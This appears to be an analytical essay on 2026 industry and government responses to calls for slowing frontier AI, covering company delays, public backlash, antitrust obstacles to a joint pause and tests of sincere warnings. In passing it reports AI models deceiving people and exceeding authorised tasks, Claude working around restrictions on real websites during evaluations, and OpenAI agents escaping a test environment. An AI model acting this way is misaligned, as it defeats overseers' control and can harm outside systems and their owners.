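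| Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model | It needed more testing and stronger monitoring | Limited internal use |
| Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | It wanted better security and alignment | Use of all current models |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | It wanted to slow recursive self-improvement | Safety work with the new model, and any work with older ones |

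OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards. Reuters also said the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the clearest case of a company stopping a release because of a failed test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The short gap may have given OpenAI time to repair the fault, or only to train a model that passed those particular tests.

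In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites during evaluations and internal work, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The step was easy and sensible, but it makes the tests less realistic, and a model may behave differently once it has real access again.

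The pretraining delay is the largest of Anthropic's steps. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that postponing it doesn't affect the models already on sale. Anthropic can use the time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It will have to study alignment on current models, because the new one doesn't exist yet.

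*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial". That is true for a company with a three-month lead, which would lose half of it, but six weeks is only about a ninth of an extra year.

The staff moves could matter more than the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior leaders, were following. Unlike a delay, this keeps slowing capability work after January and also speeds up safety work. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems, though that number is hard to judge without knowing how many were serious.

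Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's call to slow down, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Fable first and Astra second among the models it had tested. Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast", so these releases don't contradict his essay. But if a company can pace itself and still release the top-ranked model, outsiders need evidence other than releases to tell whether a company is pacing itself.

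As for Marcus's complaint, Anthropic did use a small version of the option on its own. No one has yet tried the coordinated pause that Clark and Favaro wrote about in June.

### Did alarm cause the restraint?

It is hard to tell whether the warnings of 2026 caused the delays that followed, because nobody can observe the same companies in a year without the statement, the essays and the protests. The evidence has to come from the order of events, the reasons people give for their actions, and how well each step fits its supposed cause.

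The Hugging Face incident can't have started the calls for a slowdown, because Anthropic published its June post before OpenAI disclosed the incident. It may not have prompted the staff statement either. More than 1,100 people at competing companies had signed the statement by the day it was published, and organising that probably took longer than a week, though the incident may have persuaded some of them to sign.

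Testimony is a little more helpful here, as Amodei attributes the change of mind to faster progress and to the incident, not to campaigners. If that is accurate, the same events frightened people and gave companies a practical reason to hold back, and the companies might have held back even if nobody had raised the alarm. But people don't always know or admit why they changed their minds, and a chief executive has reasons to prefer an account in which the company acted on evidence and not under pressure.

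Some of the steps can be explained without general alarm about AI. Anthropic cut off internet access after its model misused it. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if nobody had been talking about extinction, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Alarm could still have influenced how strict the tests were, or whether OpenAI told anyone.

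The pretraining delay is a better candidate because Amodei says no incident prompted it, but it has many other possible explanations. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If the company delayed training to answer these critics, alarm did cause restraint, but by threatening the company's reputation rather than by convincing it. If a technical problem caused the delay, alarm only provided a respectable reason for it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic announced the change on the last day of November and had never published the original schedule.

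The restraint would be more convincing if Anthropic had sacrificed a lot for it, but how much it sacrificed is also unclear. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show whether investors liked the caution, thought six weeks trivial, or were reacting to rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The closest available comparison is 2023, when no laboratory acted on the pause letter, so alarm alone was not enough. By 2026 the models were stronger and had broken into real systems, company insiders were among those raising the alarm, and developers had tests with clear criteria for failure. Because these changes happened together, the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

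Comparing companies would provide better evidence. If two developers got similar results on the same safety test, and the one with more worried leaders or staff held its model back for longer, that would suggest that worry affects delays independently of test results. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could collect such cases by recording planned dates, test results and changes of plan as they happen. They could start with Anthropic's next decision. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. If the company told its evaluators before then what would satisfy it, they could judge whether it had based its decision on that standard or on its schedule.

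## How governments and critics answered those calls

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he was resigning in protest. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as telling the BBC afterwards that, unless progress slowed, there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

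The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon and Amodei seem to have differed less about the danger than about what to do. Coxon left, while Amodei stayed and proposed building the same technology more slowly.

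Polling by Blue Rose Research suggests that AI gained more prominence with the public in one week than in the entire past year, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Amodei's essay and his rivals' endorsements came within days of the resignation, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Coxon.

### Who amplified the backlash

People who warn about AI soon came under attack. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets with keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the evaluator METR, or argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each became much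 more common straight after the resignation.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the government. They included the White House, the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, political groups such as Leading The Future, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

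People with money or power at stake very probably made the backlash louder. It is less clear whether anyone coordinated it. Johnston selected accounts because they were spreading these arguments, so the sample can't show what share of all the criticism those accounts produced. Even without coordination, one would expect criticism to rise suddenly after posts with more than 100 million views. Some frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

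Johnston concedes that safety advocacy also has money behind it, with many well-funded groups trying to warn the public about AI. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks calls these groups the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and says they include former Biden officials. Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the elections and to growing competition from open-source AI.

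Funding can help explain why an argument reaches so many people, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. A campaign in September also can't explain why most Americans polled in May already said AI was moving too fast.

### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Trump first responded on 13 September, when he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) describes posts from the next day in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

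Basu notes that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking it. Doing so could turn a belief about technology into a test of party loyalty. But at the end of the month, more than half of Republicans still said in the Associated Press poll that AI was developing too fast. Without the same poll from before his posts, nobody can tell whether he had changed any minds.

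Trump's government restrains AI companies when it chooses to. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted that he had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Two weeks after the posts, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on audits and internal controls. But Trump rejected a general slowdown and binding rules, which would limit the government's discretion as well as the companies'.

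*AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, a TechRadar opinion piece from 16 September, takes its headline from a remark by the vice president. It criticizes AI companies for not naming any model that this caution would delay. The criticism was fair at the time, but Anthropic announced specific delays in November.

Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks argued product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Sacks saw no need to replace liability with official approval of models, and accused the companies of wanting a break from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Axios reports that he later called Amodei's November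 plan "regulatory capture".

Beijing was also hostile, but its complaint was different. It said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In his essay, Amodei had proposed agreements with authoritarian governments but had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. Guo seems to have objected mainly to that description of China. He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous in the remarks TechRadar quotes.

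John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar he had been leaning towards thinking the calls were "purely performative", but decided their sincerity hardly mattered while both governments wanted to keep going. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that sees little harm in losing control of AI will race whatever its rival does. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax is in that position. Better inspections alone wouldn't persuade him to pause, because he would race even if he trusted his rival to pause.

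### Why antitrust law matters to a joint slowdown

Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But such an agreement between competitors may be illegal in the United States.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the antitrust problem with a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

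The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause at every company developing something similar. Felstead compares several versions:

- **Each company decides for itself.** This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- **Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses.** This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failure still reduces another's output.
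- **The companies sign an agreement with one another.** This carries the most risk, since a court might condemn it automatically.

Companies need commitments, inspections and penalties before they can trust one another to pause, but these measures also make a pause look like a cartel. A plaintiff could use each of them to prove that an agreement existed.

A court might not accept safety as an excuse either. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss to find out.

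Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay. They sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide, arguing that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the chief executives' public replies to Amodei and the July staff statement. It isn't obvious that endorsing an essay amounts to an agreement, and the new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November could also make it harder to show that customers lost anything. Still, the plaintiffs used a public request for government help as evidence of a conspiracy, which gives companies a good reason to be careful about what they say to one another.

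Amodei had expected this kind of trouble and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies, or at least made them possible. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

Few specialists support going that far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed it, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing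 law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance would help, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A law would be more reliable. If Congress required every company to stop at a certain level of capability, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Amodei's November plan takes this approach. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement, but it doesn't justify a broad exemption, and it doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone.

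### The case that the warnings serve the companies

The charge of self-interest is most persuasive when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford that, but a start-up with $100 million in the bank would be in serious trouble. The leading companies would gain from the rule even if they had proposed it out of genuine fear. If they could also agree on how fast to improve their models, they would have less reason to worry about competition from one another.

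Speaking for himself, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and an antitrust exemption at the same time, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), the columnist Timothy Carney calls big business the father of these rules. He thinks "capture" is too weak a word because it suggests that companies take over rules somebody else made.

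Frightening claims about a model may also help sell it. A customer who hears that it might take over the internet could reasonably conclude that it is capable enough for business tasks such as accounting.

Three writers suspicious of the calls make different arguments. Karpf believes Amodei means what he says but thinks he puts commercial ambition first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf objects most to letting the industry supervise itself. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects embedded evaluators without that government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Evaluators on modest salaries would sit beside highly paid engineers and eventually apply for their jobs.

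Amodei's November plan addresses part of this by making the access compulsory and letting government agencies block models. It doesn't remove the temptation for inspectors to take better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Reed Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If that is right, a slower pace could suit the companies even if no rule burdened their competitors.

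Philip Ball's claim that the extinction story comes from the AI industry goes further than either of these and is the least convincing of the three. The industry may have spread the story and profited from it, but it didn't invent it, since Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The companies could also gain only so much, because a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would help everyone behind them. Self-interest therefore explains support for rules that bind rivals much better than it explains a company's decision to delay its own model. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize their business sense, but his question is also a good one for Sacks and Ferguson, since the same rule can't both ruin the leading companies and protect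 them.

### What self-interest leaves unexplained

Burglars exist even though locksmiths profit from warning about them. Similarly, a company's motive is a reason to check its claims and to keep the company from writing the rules alone, but it is not evidence that the claims are false.

People with no AI products to sell make the same claims, including Bengio, Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a ban that would destroy the companies' main business. Outsiders can have other interests, such as grants, book sales or a reputation to defend, but these don't depend on the success of Anthropic or OpenAI.

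Some of the restraint has also been costly. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Anthropic went public ten weeks after he resigned, so he may have given up a great deal of money. That is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, though people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. It is only weak evidence about whether the executives who stayed are sincere.

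The companies' own sacrifices are harder to interpret. Anthropic delayed a training run, and OpenAI paused training in July and again in late September, when its agents escaped a test environment for the second time. These steps slowed the companies down, but a company might take them just to avoid another embarrassing accident. If the September warnings were meant as advertising, they also harmed the companies. Within a week they had brought a lawsuit and the president's open hostility, though the companies may not have expected either.

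### How to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one

Both kinds of warning can be worded the same way, so it is more useful to look at what a company does when honesty would reduce its profit.

| What to look at | What a sincere warning would lead one to expect | What a strategic warning would lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The rules a company supports | They restrict its own strongest models and exempt small developers | They impose fixed costs that newcomers can't afford |
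| What it does if rivals don't follow | It holds back a particular model anyway, at least for a while | It talks about slowing down but changes no plans |
| What it tells different audiences | Investors and customers hear the same estimate of the risk as legislators | The risk shrinks when the company is raising money |
| Private messages | Staff and directors express the same worry | They discuss the warnings as marketing or lobbying |
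| Its response to evidence | It says in advance what results would reassure it | The warnings follow the political calendar whatever the tests find |

Amodei's November plan does fairly well on the first test, since it covers only companies at or near the frontier. But a challenger that had nearly caught up would face the same restrictions. Anthropic's delays count in its favour on the second test, although they were short. Private messages would be the most informative evidence, and the subscribers' lawsuit could reveal some of them if a judge lets it go ahead.

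Many people will turn out to be both sincere and strategic. A chief executive can be deeply worried about AI and still prefer the version of a law that hurts competitors most. The same tests help in judging opponents of regulation. If an investor in AI companies calls the danger a psyop, it is reasonable to ask whether that investor says the same in private.

### Which of these answers is dismissal

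Trump dismissed the risk as a "hoax". He may be right that AI will never take over the world, since nobody knows whether it will. But "hoax" means that people are making the danger up, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who took a supportive call from Trump during an interview on 14 September, has described the risks as overblown. That is a milder dismissal, and more defensible if he can say which step in the argument is wrong.

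Karpf argues that companies shouldn't manage the risk themselves. He is demanding stronger government control, though people often hear this as dismissal because it comes with so much scorn for chief executives. The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, is more alarmed than many safety researchers. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", but also proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The weakness of this position in 2026 was that its supporters wanted to put the government in charge while the president called the danger a hoax. Until that changes, imperfect restraint by the companies may be the only kind available.

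Sacks is harder to classify because he took part in both the debate over slowing down and the dismissal of the alarm. He told the companies to slow down by themselves, which was an argument about who should decide and what the companies should get in return. But he and his co-hosts also suggested that the alarm was a psyop. That was dismissal because they offered an accusation about motives in place of an answer about the danger.

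Other people accept that the risk is real but think slowing down would be worse, usually because China might take the lead. They aren't dismissing the risk if they have compared the two dangers. Amodei takes both seriously, and Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes handing the lead to less careful developers. Trump makes the same argument about China, but he doesn't weigh it against any danger from AI itself. The argument is strong against a long American pause that China ignores, but much weaker against a wait shorter than the American lead or a pause that both countries could verify. Anyone who makes it in good faith should therefore want to know how long that lead is and support work on inspections that could show whether China had stopped too.
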